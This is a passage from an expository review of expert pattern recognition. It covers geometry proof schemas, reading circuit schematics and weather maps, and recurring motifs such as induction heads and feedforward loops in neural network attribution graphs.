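2. Sides YW and ZW are equal.
3. The angles at Y and Z are equal.
4. The two angles at X are equal.
5. The two angles at W are equal.

The ways-to-prove are the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 4}, {2, 5}, {4, 5}, {3, 4} and {3, 5}. Proving both statements in any one pair is enough to conclude that the triangles are congruent and that the other three part-statements are true. The remaining four of the ten possible pairs are left out because each, together with the shared side, gives two sides and an angle that isn't between them, and two triangles can match in those three parts without being congruent.

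A simpler schema covers a line that meets a second line at right angles somewhere along the second line's length. Its whole-statement is that the lines are perpendicular. Its part-statements are that the angle on one side is a right angle, that the angle on the other side is too, and that the two angles are equal. Any one of these part-statements is enough to prove the rest.

### One proof, by rules and by schemas

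In one of the problems, point D lies on side AC of triangle ABC, and a line joins B to D. The givens are that angle ADB is a right angle and that BD cuts angle ABC into two equal angles. The goal is to prove that D is the midpoint of AC. The proof takes seven steps using textbook rules.

| Step in the written proof | Place in the schema plan |
|---|---|
| 1. AC and BD are perpendicular | First inference: proves the perpendicular-lines schema |
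| 2. Angles ADB and CDB are equal | Part-statement of that schema |
| 3. Angles ABD and CBD are equal | Meaning of the second given |
| 4. BD is equal to itself | Built into the figure, as the shared side |
| 5. Triangles ABD and CBD are congruent | Second inference: proves the shared-side schema |
| 6. AD and DC are equal | Part-statement of that schema |
| 7. D is the midpoint of AC | Meaning of the goal |

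The schema plan has only two inferences, but part of the saving depends on how one counts. Steps 3 and 7 only translate a term into its definition, which Koedinger and Anderson treat as reading the problem, so they don't count as inferences. Including them would make the comparison seven steps against four.

One expert planned this proof in 13 seconds. The expert read the first given, said that the lines were "perpendicular on both sides", read the second given and said "we're done". They did not mention the shared side or look at the goal until after saying this.

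The schemas explain how the expert could finish the proof without knowing what to prove. The figure has seven part-statements. After the second given, the expert knew four of them, including the equal angles at B and at D. Those two are the pair {4, 5} in the shared-side schema, so the other three part-statements followed at once. With all seven established, the goal had to be among them.

### Which steps the experts skipped

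Koedinger and Anderson analysed 12 solutions by five people who thought aloud as they worked: two mathematics graduate students, two psychology researchers with long experience of geometry, and a high-school geometry teacher. Four of them contributed one solution each, and the other contributed eight. All five skipped steps while planning and filled them in when they wrote down or explained the finished proof.

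Koedinger and Anderson listed every step in each person's final proof and checked whether the person had mentioned it during planning. If the experts were planning with schemas, they should have mentioned the whole-statements and skipped most of the other steps.

| | Expert mentioned the step | Expert skipped the step |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a mention | 29 | 14 |
| Model predicted a skip | 3 | 51 |

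The model correctly predicted whether the experts would skip a step in 80 of 97 cases (82%). The experts skipped 67% of the steps, so always predicting a skip would have been right that often, and the model improved on this by about 15 percentage points. Koedinger and Anderson report that the match was very unlikely to be chance (p < .001), but their test treats the 97 steps as independent, although two-thirds of the solutions came from one person. They also seem to have tested the model on the same think-aloud transcripts they used to build it, which is an easier test than predicting the steps of new experts.

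The model was right 94% of the time when it predicted that experts would skip a step, but only 67% of the time when it predicted that they would mention one. Perhaps the experts planned in even larger steps than the schemas allow. They may also have thought of some steps without saying them aloud, which studies of this kind can't distinguish from skipping them.

The experts seem to have skipped at least some steps entirely, rather than working through them silently. When they wrote out their proofs, they couldn't always supply the missing steps immediately, but they should have had little trouble doing so if they had just worked through them.

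All five participants were skilled, so the study can't show that novices plan differently. It does describe in detail how a recognised pattern can lead to a conclusion, which the recall experiments on chess and circuits could not. *Abstract Planning and Perceptual Chunks* also presents the schemas as a step towards explaining why experts remember problems better. The transcripts record planning, so they don't test this explanation, but it is plausible because a person who remembers that two triangles are congruent can work out five equalities from that one fact.

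### A smaller search

Koedinger and Anderson turned their account into a computer program, the Diagram Configuration model. It first searches the drawing for every figure it has a schema for and links each one to its part-statements. It then marks the givens as known and the goal as wanted. After that, it repeatedly looks for a schema with one of its ways-to-prove satisfied and marks all of that schema's part-statements as known, until it reaches the goal.

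For one of the harder problems, the shortest proof by textbook rules took seven steps. Koedinger and Anderson estimated that a program trying every first step, then every second step, and so on would visit more than a million states before finding it. Seven or eight options at each step would produce a number that large. With schemas, the shortest proof took three steps, and the same kind of search visited at most eight states.

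The program therefore does most of its work before it starts reasoning, when it finds the familiar figures. It then has only a few schemas left to connect, and it can try them in any order.

Some schemas also replace short pieces of algebra. Suppose four points A, B, C and D lie in that order on a line, and AB equals CD. Then AC equals BD, because each is one of the equal lengths plus BC. A textbook proof has to add the lengths and substitute one for another, and these steps give a rule-based search many more options to consider. An expert who knows the figure can go straight from one equality to the other.

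### Why merged rules don't explain the skipping

Several theories of the time held that people become skilled by practising basic rules until those that regularly follow one another merge into one larger rule. John Mayer's circuit program learned similarly, by working through an explanation and storing the whole chain of events as one rule. A geometry schema looks like the product of such a process, because the shared-side schema is equivalent to six rules, one for each way-to-prove, and each rule has five conclusions.

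Koedinger and Anderson give several reasons to doubt that experts learned the schemas by merging smaller rules. Any two consecutive rules could merge, so merging doesn't explain why experts regularly skip some kinds of step and not others. It would also produce many rules that the experts didn't seem to use, such as rules with two or three conclusions on the way to the one with five. Finally, experts who had built their large steps from smaller ones should still have known the smaller ones, which they needed for writing out proofs, but they had difficulty filling in skipped steps.

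Another theory is that experts plan with simplified rules that leave out minor conditions. Such rules would sometimes lead to a plan that can't work, but in these transcripts the experts' planning steps never led to a statement that was impossible to prove.

Koedinger and Anderson concluded that the schemas come from learning what the objects in the diagrams look like and what properties they have, but acknowledged that they had no detailed theory of how this happens. CHREST+ is one later attempt to model such learning, though it learns circuits from their layout rather than geometry.

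### A guarantee and a test

Each schema has a list of ways-to-prove, which serves as a test for when all the schema's statements are guaranteed to be true. This test makes it safe to skip steps, because without it, recognising a figure would only be a guess about what the drawing shows.

The computer model needs this protection because it estimates the sizes of sides and angles from the drawing and pairs up triangles that look congruent. If the drawing looks more regular than the problem requires, the model will pick out figures that aren't really there. Koedinger and Anderson consider these extra schemas harmless, since the model draws no conclusion from a schema until it has established one of the ways-to-prove.

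Many students assume that a geometry diagram is drawn to scale and accept whatever looks true without testing it. Harriman, Ni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Geometric Proof with Tech* that a reader may trust a diagram to show that one point lies between two others or that two lines cross, but has to prove that lengths are equal or that lines are perpendicular. A student may see the same two triangles as an expert, but the expert also knows which facts would make the triangles congruent.

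Chunks in circuits are less reliable than chunks in geometry. Kieras's amplifier rule, for example, holds only if a student can treat the amplifier as a black box and all its parts work. The theorems behind the triangle schema have no exceptions. The schema is also more flexible, because a person can start from whichever two facts are available, while the amplifier rule only lets them reason from input to output.

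The difference matters for long chains of reasoning. In geometry, a conclusion that follows from seven valid steps is as certain as one that follows from a single step. If each step had a 90% chance of being right and errors were independent, a chain of seven would be right less than half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

Patterns in attribution graphs would be closer to the second case, though this is an inference. Researchers have no theorem for what a familiar arrangement of features must do, so they would have to find out by experiment what each pattern reliably does and under which conditions. Without that information, a pattern might help someone remember the graph, but it wouldn't justify skipping the nodes inside it.

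### Teaching with schemas

Koedinger and Anderson built a computer tutor called ANGLE, based on their model, which used visual cues to lead students towards the experts' figures. *Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995), a review of the group's tutoring programs, reports that students who used ANGLE with a teacher closely involved in the project averaged just over five correct proofs out of eight. Students with the same teacher but no tutor averaged just over three, as did students of teachers outside the project, with or without the tutor.

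The gain was about one standard deviation, which is large for a classroom experiment, but it depended on the teacher. Anderson and colleagues report that later research suggested teachers need about a year to get used to the tutor, after which their students improve too. Harriman, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ENDER*, instead blame the content, because the experts' patterns don't match textbook rules and students therefore need special instruction that doesn't carry over easily to an ordinary course.

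Even in the successful classes, the schemas may not have caused the gains. The group's earlier geometry tutor, based on textbook rules, had raised scores by 14 points on an 80-point scale for students with a computer to themselves, which was also a gain of more than one standard deviation. Students who shared a computer gained only four points, which could have been chance. Both tutors gave students guided practice, and the comparison classes had neither tutor. A fair test of the schemas would compare the two tutors in classes with the same teachers, and nobody appears to have done that.

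Schemas can also organise the display of finished proofs. *Augmented Proof* (Harriman, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a display and reports that secondary-school students reasoned more accurately with it than with an ordinary two-column proof. *ENDER* gives details of what may be the same experiment, with 12 students, six for each display. The new display marks every established fact on the diagram, draws arrows to each step from the steps it relies on, and shows missing conditions in red. Students who used it scored 80.5% on questions about the proofs, and the others scored 58.2%.

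Nobody taught these students to recognise schemas, and the clearest gains were in finding and correcting mistakes, which the display partly does for them. The students' errors are more informative than these gains. Students with the ordinary display relied 42 times on a wrong memory of what the proof had already established, compared with 13 times for students with the new one. Students who lose track of which statements are proven can make little use of knowing the ways-to-prove.

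## Layout and reading skill in schematics and weather maps

How easily a reader sees a group in a schematic depends partly on the layout. The formal notation consists of the component symbols and the connections between them. The person drawing the schematic also chooses where to put each symbol and how to route the wires, and these choices don't affect how the circuit works. Marian Petre and Thomas Green, who study how people use technical notations, use the term "secondary notation" for placement, grouping, alignment and any other cue that conveys meaning to the reader but that the formal notation doesn't require.

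Skilled readers of a conventional schematic are therefore helped by both their own knowledge and that of the person who drew it. The studies of technicians don't clearly separate the two. Egan and Schwartz used bogus groups to show that nearness alone didn't explain their results, and Geiselman and colleagues only predicted that experts would cope better with bad drawings.

### Two resistors in a column

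A voltage divider has two resistors in series between a supply and ground, the point from which engineers measure the circuit's other voltages. Engineers usually draw one resistor above the other, with the supply at the top, ground at the bottom and the output wire leaving from between the resistors. If the upper resistor is 8 ohms, the lower one 16 ohms and the supply 12 volts, the output is 8 volts. An experienced reader immediately recognises this column as a voltage divider.

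Suppose the top of the column goes to a second ground symbol instead of the supply. All the ground symbols in a schematic normally stand for the same point, even with no line between them. Both resistors then connect the output wire to ground, so they are in parallel. The column still looks like a voltage divider, and only the symbol at the top shows that it isn't one.

A more helpful drawing of the same circuit would place the resistors side by side, with the output wire along the top and a single ground line along the bottom. The list of components and connections would be identical, but most readers would immediately see a parallel pair.

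### One circuit drawn well and badly

In 1992 Petre and Green published interviews with five engineers who had each designed digital electronics for more than ten years. Oberlander's *Grice for graphics* (1995) reproduces two of their drawings of the same circuit. The good drawing keeps related components together, while the bad one scatters them. The bad drawing's symmetry also makes unrelated components look like a pair. Its wires take long detours, and some have bends left over from earlier edits.

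The worst fault in the bad drawing is a pair of gates that looks like a flip-flop but isn't one. A flip-flop is a bistable circuit, like the one in Kieras's second experiment, and a simple one has two gates that feed each other. People usually draw one gate above the other, with the two feedback wires crossing between them. A beginner would see only two gates, so this fault is most likely to mislead someone who has already learned the flip-flop as a chunk.

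Oberlander explains such faults with the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation, in which listeners assume that a speaker is trying to be helpful. If someone says that a man jumped on his horse and rode away, listeners assume that he did so in that order. Readers likewise assume that whoever drew the circuit had a reason for putting two symbols together. If the layout gives a false impression, they have to trace the wires to discover the true connections. Oberlander concludes that a drawing should be as orderly as the circuit requires but no more, so it should neither scatter related parts nor add false symmetry.

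The same thing can happen when a computer draws the diagram. Marks and Reiter, whose work Oberlander builds on, wrote a program that lays out network diagrams. They argued that if such a program left a gap in a row of identical disk drives, readers would look for a difference between the drives on either side.

The engineers also told Petre and Green that their design software was good at searching for connections but not for functions. For example, an engineer could find everything wired to a particular chip but couldn't find all the parts that served as a filter. Layout can supply some of the missing information about function.

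Petre and Green compared the two drawings through their own analysis and didn't time people reading them. A 1989 experiment by Curtis and colleagues did measure the effect of layout, using program documentation in nine formats. Blackwell, Whitley and colleagues report in *Cognitive Factors in Programming with Diagrams* that spatial arrangement had only small effects on professional programmers, mostly in tasks that depended on the order in which a program ran its steps. But all the formats were orderly, so the experiment provides little evidence about the damage a misleading layout can do.

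### Reading skill among designers and programmers

Petre and Green's *Learning to Read Graphics* (1993) and Petre's *Why looking isn't always seeing* (1995) argue that people have to learn to read diagrams. Both draw on research with LabVIEW, a programming language whose programs look much like circuit diagrams, with boxes joined by wires.

In the experiments behind these papers, people answered questions about short programs. For each question, they had to work out either which action would follow from given conditions or which conditions would produce a given action. Blackwell and colleagues report that people took twice as long to answer with LabVIEW diagrams as with text.

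Green and Petre extended this work to electronics designers in *When Visual Programs are Harder to Read than Textual Programs* (1992). In one task, people judged whether two programs shown side by side were the same. Arab (2017), in slides summarising the paper, reports that people were quickest when comparing two texts and slowest with two diagrams. So the diagrams were hard to read even for people who worked with circuit drawings.

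Petre and Green also observed that the expert electronics designers tended to use similar reading strategies, which they chose to suit the type of question. The LabVIEW programmers, who were relative novices, varied much more, and some changed strategy mid-task. The designers noticed and used groups in the layout, while the programmers seemed unaware of them.

Petre and Green attribute these differences to experience. That is plausible, but the two groups also had different professions, and LabVIEW was much newer than the schematic, so its users had less time to develop shared conventions.

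Petre, Blackwell and Green (1998), in *Cognitive Questions in Software Visualisation*, write that novices tend to lack a method for searching a diagram and mistake whatever stands out for what matters, while experts know which details to ignore. Few of the layout conventions that experts rely on are written down, and some vary between groups of specialists, so a newcomer can't simply look them up. *Why looking isn’t always seeing* therefore treats the choice between text and graphics as less important than whether a notation supports the conventions that experts expect.

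Researchers have had trouble finding a general ability behind this skill. In *Some Evidence for Graphical Readership, Paradigm Preference, and the Match-Mismatch Conjecture*, Chattratichart and Kuljis gave first-year university students a standard test of tracing paths through a diagram. Among the 41 students who went on to the main experiment, test scores didn't correlate with how well they understood diagrams of programs.

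A questionnaire covered 11 other possible influences, including earlier experience with programming and flow diagrams. Only an interest in construction toys such as Lego helped to predict performance. This could easily be a chance result, because only 42 students answered the questionnaire and average interest in the toys varied little across the four performance groups, from 3.6 to 4.0 out of 5.

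### Ten students and an unfamiliar circuit

Ridgway and Cox, in *Investigating Student Approaches to Rearranging Circuit Diagrams*, tested what happens when a circuit doesn't have its usual layout. They interviewed ten electrical engineering students from all four undergraduate years at the University of Nottingham. Each student had 15 minutes to redraw a seven-resistor circuit as one diagram with a single ground line, while thinking aloud. The original diagram was in two separate parts, with several ground symbols and some resistors drawn diagonally. Three points were labelled A, B and C, and A appeared in both parts.

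Most students began by looking for a familiar layout. They usually started with the left-hand part, which resembled problems they had seen before, but most did not notice the ground connection at its top left until later. The four resistors in that part were all in parallel, because A and B were electrically the same point and each resistor connected that point to ground. Some students mistook a group of resistors for a voltage divider.

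The students used two methods. In the more common one, which Ridgway and Cox call component-focused, they grouped resistors that looked as if they belonged together and then worked out how to connect the groups. All ten quickly saw that the four resistors formed two parallel pairs. They had more trouble working out how the pairs were connected, and some never realised that A and B were the same point. One student abandoned a correct pairing after deciding that the two resistors were side by side but not in parallel.

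In the ground-focused method, students drew the ground line first and then attached each component to it according to its connections. These students hesitated less, but that doesn't prove the method is better, because students who understood the circuit may have been more likely to choose it. Still, a student who starts from the connections is less likely to group two resistors just because they are close together, which is the main danger of the other method.

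Eight of the ten students ended up with electrically equivalent circuits, but their drawings looked quite different. Students on the same degree course had evidently not learned a standard layout for this circuit. A chunk that depended on an exact arrangement of symbols would be of limited use for reading all eight drawings.

Ridgway and Cox conclude that some students rely too much on pattern recognition, and recommend teaching with unconventional drawings. Their evidence is suggestive, but no students redrew a conventional version of the circuit, so the study can't show how much of the difficulty came from the layout. No experienced engineers attempted the task either.

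### Isobars that continue off the map

Weather maps allow a cleaner test of the reader's knowledge, because the drawer has much less freedom. A cold front has to be drawn where it is. Most of the lines are isobars, which join places with the same atmospheric pressure, so their positions depend on the measurements. If experts group the markings differently from novices, the reason can't simply be that the drawer placed related markings together.

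In the 1990s Richard Lowe, an education researcher at Curtin University in Australia, compared how meteorologists and other people read weather maps. In the main example, a map of Australia shows one set of curved isobars in the south-west corner and another in the south-east. The middle isobar of the western set and the top isobar of the eastern set are parts of the same line, which continues below the bottom edge of the map, although the two sets are far apart and look separate.

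*Cognitive Science Approaches To Understanding Diagrammatic Representations* (Cheng, Lowe and Scaife, 1999) describes a 1993 study in which Lowe asked people to group the markings on this map. Novices typically treated the two corners as separate groups, while professional meteorologists combined them. The novices' grouping fits what is on the page, but a reader has to know how isobars behave beyond the edge of the map to see the meteorologists' grouping.

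Ground symbols in a schematic present a similar problem, because a reader has to know that they all stand for the same point. Ridgway and Cox's students had surely learned this convention, but many still overlooked a ground connection when the layout suggested a different grouping.

Lowe (1996), in *Background knowledge and the construction of a situational representation from a diagram*, used the same map to study why people grouped its markings as they did. The participants were eight meteorologists, all forecasters from the Perth weather office with 3 to 30 years of experience, and eight trainee teachers with degrees in various subjects, who knew weather maps mainly from television and newspapers. Everyone used cards to sort the markings into groups at three levels, then explained why the markings in each group belonged together.

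The non-meteorologists grouped the markings mainly by appearance and position. The forecasters mentioned these too, but fitted them into an account of the weather and gave more weight to what the markings meant.

Sometimes both principles lead to the same group. Cold fronts, for example, appear as heavy barbed lines, which stand out to anyone and also matter to a forecaster. A novice might group such markings correctly without understanding them, so the most informative markings are those whose appearance and meaning conflict, like the isobars in the two corners.

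Lowe also asked meteorologists and non-meteorologists to draw the map they expected for the following day. *Diagram prediction and higher order structures in mental representation* reports that the two groups spaced and aligned the markings differently, and that the non-meteorologists' arrangements made no particular meteorological sense. This task is useful because it didn't depend on how well people could explain themselves, whereas in the sorting study the forecasters had a professional vocabulary for justifying their groupings and the graduates didn't. Both grouping studies also used a single map, so the contrast between the two corners may be unusually sharp.

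### Knowledge and convention together

The evidence suggests that skilled grouping depends on both the reader's knowledge and the drawer's conventions. Lowe's forecasters could group markings that the layout separated, so knowledge can override appearance. But an expert's knowledge also includes how other experts draw. Petre and Green's designers made good use of conventional layout, and a false flip-flop can mislead only a reader who knows what a flip-flop normally looks like.

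Nobody appears to have measured how much layout and knowledge of circuits each contribute to reading schematics. Researchers could give experts and novices good and bad drawings of the same circuits and score their recall by functional unit. Experts who relied only on their knowledge of circuits should recall the same chunks from both drawings, while experts who relied only on layout should recall whatever groups the drawer had put on the page.

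Readers of attribution graphs would probably have to depend more on their own knowledge, though this is an inference. The person who draws a schematic usually knows what the parts do and can place them accordingly. Researchers make an attribution graph to find out what its parts do, so at first nobody knows enough to arrange the nodes by function. Until someone does, a neat cluster on the screen may not reflect any shared function.

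## Recurring patterns named in neural networks

Engineers reuse the rectifier, so a technician who has learned it will meet it again in other schematics. The connections inside a neural network come from training, which makes many small adjustments to improve the network's output, rather than from a designer. Researchers therefore have to find out afterwards whether any arrangement recurs and what it does. They use the term "motif" for a small pattern of nodes and connections that recurs across graphs. A functional motif has a known job, as a rectifier does, while a statistical motif is only known to appear more often than expected by chance.

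In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) took the term "motif" from systems biology, where understanding one motif helps with every network that contains it. They thought motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits. Their examples came from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories such as dog breeds. They studied its neurons, the basic units of the network, and the weights that connect them. Activity in one neuron raises the activity of the next if the weight between them is positive, and lowers it if the weight is negative. An attribution graph covers a single prompt, but these weights are the same for every image, so a pattern in them is a lasting part of the network.

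### Rotated detectors and dog heads

One of these motifs is equivariance, in which a network has several transformed copies of the same detector. InceptionV1 has a family of ten neurons that respond to curved lines, each to a curve in a different orientation. If someone rotates the image, the neuron that was responding gradually stops and the next one in the family takes over. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the definition as

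*f*(*g* · *x*) = *g* · *f*(*x*).

Here *x* is a patch of the image, *f*(*x*) is the list of the ten neurons' activities, and *g* is a rotation. For the curve detectors, rotating the patch has approximately the same effect as shifting every activity along the list by the matching number of places.

Each curve detector has positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer with the same orientation, and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. The positive weights lie along the shape of the curve. The next detector in the family has the same pattern of weights, rotated.

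If two layers each have four curve detectors, spaced a quarter turn apart, there are 16 sets of weights between them. If the weights depended only on the angle between two detectors, a reader would need to learn just four sets: one for the same orientation, one for the opposite orientation, and one for a quarter turn in each direction. With ten evenly spaced detectors in each layer, the number would fall from 100 to 10.

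Olah and colleagues compared equivariance to the same function pasted many times into a program, which a programmer needs to understand only once. Networks like InceptionV1 already apply each detector at every position in the image, so researchers can study one neuron instead of tens of thousands of copies. Olah and colleagues hoped that designing new networks with other symmetries built in, such as rotation, might make their early layers simpler by "another order of magnitude". They didn't measure how much equivariance reduces what people have to read, or estimate the reduction for existing networks.

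They also mention two drawbacks. Finding the families can mean looking through a great many neurons. A copy may also be wired slightly differently from the rest, and a reader who assumes it is identical will miss the exception. They chose the curve detectors in their example for their unusually clean weights, which make the pattern easy to see.

A person who learned this motif would need something like one of Gobet and Simon's templates, with the wiring as the fixed core and the orientation as a slot. People may need practice with several orientations before they can use such a template, since chess players remembered positions less well in mirror image.

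The second motif, unioning over cases, appears in the part of InceptionV1 that recognises dogs' heads. Over several layers, one group of neurons detects heads facing left and another detects heads facing right. The two groups inhibit each other at each stage, which sharpens the difference between them. A later neuron has positive weights from both groups, so it responds to a head facing either way, much as the bridge rectifier gives the same output whichever pair of diodes is conducting.

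Keeping the cases separate allows the network to detect whether the parts are in the right places, whereas a simpler method might respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. For example, the neurons that detect a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side. But some connections bypass the two groups and run more directly from parts of the head to the final detectors, so the motif describes most but not all of the circuit.

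Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in several other image networks, including AlexNet and VGG19. They described their evidence that features and circuits recur across networks as anecdotal. They ran a better test in their work on equivariance, training a new network with 16 built-in rotations for half of its neurons. It classified images badly, but as they had predicted, it learned curve detectors and several other families they knew from InceptionV1.

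### How an induction head copies a word

The best-known functional motif in language models is the induction head. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its two main kinds of components are attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP blocks, which contain the neurons and process the information at each token separately.

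An induction head continues a sequence that has appeared before. Suppose a text mentions "Marian Petre" and later reaches the word "Marian" again. If each word is one token, the model can predict "Petre" in three steps:

1. When "Petre" first appears, an attention head in an early layer copies information to it from the token before. The position of "Petre" now also carries the information that "Marian" came just before it.
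2. At the second "Marian", the induction head, which is in a later layer, matches the current word against this stored information. The match is at "Petre", because that is the token that followed "Marian" last time.
3. The induction head copies information about "Petre" to the current position, which makes "Petre" more likely as the next token.

The motif therefore needs two heads, though its name refers only to the second. It works for any pair of tokens, including a name absent from the training data. Someone who knows the motif can predict what it will do in a new text, much as Kieras's students could predict an amplifier's output.

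A reader might not recognise an induction head in the attribution graphs described so far. These graphs show what information an attention head moves, but they don't explain why the head gets it from a particular place. A graph for this text could show an influence from "Petre" to the final prediction, but it wouldn't show the match with "Marian", which is the step that makes this an induction head.

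### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it a prompt much like the Dallas one described earlier, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The attribution graph again shows both a route through Texas and a direct one, along with other paths:

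- Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which activate features that promote the word "Austin".
- Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals in general, and these also activate the "Austin" features.
- The Texas features and the general capital features each raise the probability of "Austin" directly as well.
- The Dallas features also have a direct positive effect on "Austin", without going through Texas.

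Each item in this description is a group of features that the researchers merged under one label. The graph also comes from a replacement model, which uses learned features in place of neurons, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the general capital features, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the general capital features, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

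The direct and indirect paths from Dallas form a coherent feedforward loop, a motif that biologists often find in living cells. In a feedforward loop, one node influences another both directly and through an intermediate node. The loop is coherent if both routes push the final node in the same direction. A reader who knew the motif would look for the direct path even after finding the one through Texas. Anyone who missed the direct path might wrongly conclude that the answer depends entirely on the model first identifying the state.

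When "Oakland" replaced "Dallas" in the prompt, the graph had the same structure, but with features for California and Sacramento. Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Some replacements that weren't US states required a stronger intervention to change the answer.

This makes the arrangement a good candidate for a template, with slots for the city, state and capital. The swap is better evidence than the similar graphs alone because it shows that features from one prompt can have the same function in another.

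### Other patterns in attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues also list patterns that they noticed across many graphs.

| Pattern | What it looks like in a graph | Example |
|---|---|---|
| From input to output | Paths begin with features for the words of the prompt, pass through more abstract ones and end with features that promote particular words | Dallas, then Texas, then "Austin" |
| Several paths | One node influences another by routes of different lengths | The direct and indirect paths from Dallas |
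| Repeated features | The same feature is active on neighbouring tokens, usually with similar connections | Features that keep track of the context |
| Long-range connections | An edge skips many layers | An equals sign promotes simple numbers as the answer |
| Information at punctuation | Important features are active on a line break, full stop or comma | Possible rhymes on the line break before a line of verse |
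| Default circuits | A feature is active unless something suppresses it | Features for being unable to answer a question |
| Early attention | The last token has nodes in all layers, while earlier tokens have them mainly in early layers | Common but not universal |
| Features with several aspects | Different parts of a feature's meaning matter in different prompts | A feature for law and government in Texas helps to produce "Austin" |
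| Lower confidence | A late feature makes the expected word less likely | A feature that works against "Austin" |
| Routine features | Many nodes do something basic and obvious | Features for numbers in an addition problem |

Default circuits are perhaps the pattern most like a functional unit in a schematic. When someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku a question, features for its role as an assistant activate features for being unable to answer. If the question is about a famous person such as Michael Jordan, features for a familiar name suppress the "unable to answer" features, and the model answers. A reader who knows this pattern can ask what switched the default off. In one case, the model invented an answer, apparently because it recognised an author's name without knowing which papers the author had written.

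Most of the other patterns describe where features tend to be or what kinds exist, rather than a small set of connections that performs a function. They could still help a reader get started, as the convention that signals run from left to right helps with a schematic. Recognizing routine features may be especially useful, because a reader can often skip them when looking for the part of the computation that determines the answer.

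Lindsey and colleagues don't report how often each pattern occurs. They say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present mainly the successes, so patterns that are easy to recognise may be over-represented in the list. Their method also makes long-range connections more prominent, because their type of learned feature can influence many later layers at once.

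### Whether the same parts come back

The Dallas and Oakland graphs have the same arrangement but different features for the city, the state and the answer. Most studies of recurrence measure only how often the same nodes reappear.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares how GPT-2 Medium, an early language model, performs two tasks. In the first, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and must name Matthew as the recipient. In the second, it reads a list of objects with their colours and must give the colour of one of them.

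Both circuits begin with induction heads and similar heads that detect a repeated word. In the name task, "Robert" appears twice, and a second set of heads uses the repetition to stop later heads from attending to "Robert". The later heads then copy the remaining name. In the colour task, the repeated word is the object in the question, and the second set of heads guides the copying heads towards the right colour.

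Of the 32 attention heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. Merullo and colleagues also changed four heads in the colour task so that its circuit worked more like the one for names, and accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. Two tasks can share a head without using it in the same way, but this result suggests that the shared heads had similar functions in both.

The connections themselves recur to some extent in a vision transformer, an image model built from the same kinds of parts as a language model. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) searched for the circuit, or set of connections, that such a model needs to recognise one class of object, such as a breed of dog. When they repeated the search with different images of the same class, the circuits had an overlap of between 0.6 and 0.8, measured as the number of connections in both circuits divided by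 the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 connections each would share 75 at an overlap of 0.6 and about 89 at 0.8.

Circuits for related classes, such as two breeds of corgi, had more in common than circuits for a corgi and a revolver. Żukowska and colleagues think the circuits for a single class differ because the model has several ways to do the same thing, and a search can find any one of them. Each circuit came from 128 images, so attribution graphs for individual prompts are likely to vary more.

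Li and Subramani (2026) measured this variation in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* They used five language models and six tasks, including addition and science questions, and found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task. Each circuit was the 10% of nodes that most influenced the answer. They then calculated what share of a typical circuit consisted of nodes that appeared in at least half of that task's circuits.

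They also tested whether the common nodes were specific to the task. They switched off those nodes and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from switching off another task's common nodes. Each table cell has two figures because they estimated influence with two methods.

| Type of node | Share of a circuit made up of common nodes (median) | Extra accuracy lost by switching off the task's own nodes |
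|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% or 78.4% | 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points |
| Neurons | 3.9% or 4.5% | 29.4 or 26.8 percentage points |

The large parts recur, but they are much the same for every task. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 parts were common to all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks, each with 8,192 neurons. A reader who recognises such a block in a new graph learns little about the task. Readers can learn much more from the neurons, but few of them recur from one example to the next.

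The 4% figure for neurons is less discouraging than it seems. These models have at least 229,000 neurons, so a circuit with 10% of them has about 23,000, and 4% of that is some 900 neurons. Most of the others in the circuit may have mattered little, since switching off only the common neurons hurt performance a lot on most tasks. But 900 neurons are far too many to learn one by one. A reader would also need to know how they work together, but Li and Subramani compared nodes, not the connections between them.

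The circuits also depend on the method used to find them. For large parts, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, while one method's circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. People who learned to read graphs made with one method might therefore have to learn again to read graphs made with the other.

Li and Subramani tested learned features in one small model, Gemma 2 2B, and the features recurred slightly more often than neurons but much less often than the large parts. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for graphs that explain how a model represents a concept, such as toxicity or sentiment. Across 100 prompts, the graphs for one concept differed mostly at the periphery, and the features most useful for predicting the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. This shows that the graphs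 share a core, but random features may be so rare that even these features don't appear often.

These results don't support learning a list of individual neurons or features, because too few of them recur. Arrangements like the one from Dallas to Austin are more promising, since different features can fill the same positions. The studies of node reuse would miss that kind of recurrence, just as counting how often the same diode appears in two power supplies would miss how often four diodes form a rectifier.

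### Neurons or learned features

An arrangement may recur in graphs with one kind of node but not in graphs with another. Researchers make learned features by training a second model to describe the first model's activity in simpler terms, and one feature can represent the combined activity of many neurons. Suppose the Texas feature in the Dallas graph corresponds to 20 neurons, and the "Austin" feature to 20 others. The one edge between the two features could then become 400 much weaker edges between neurons. Pruning might remove most of these and hide the loop, even though the model was doing the same thing.

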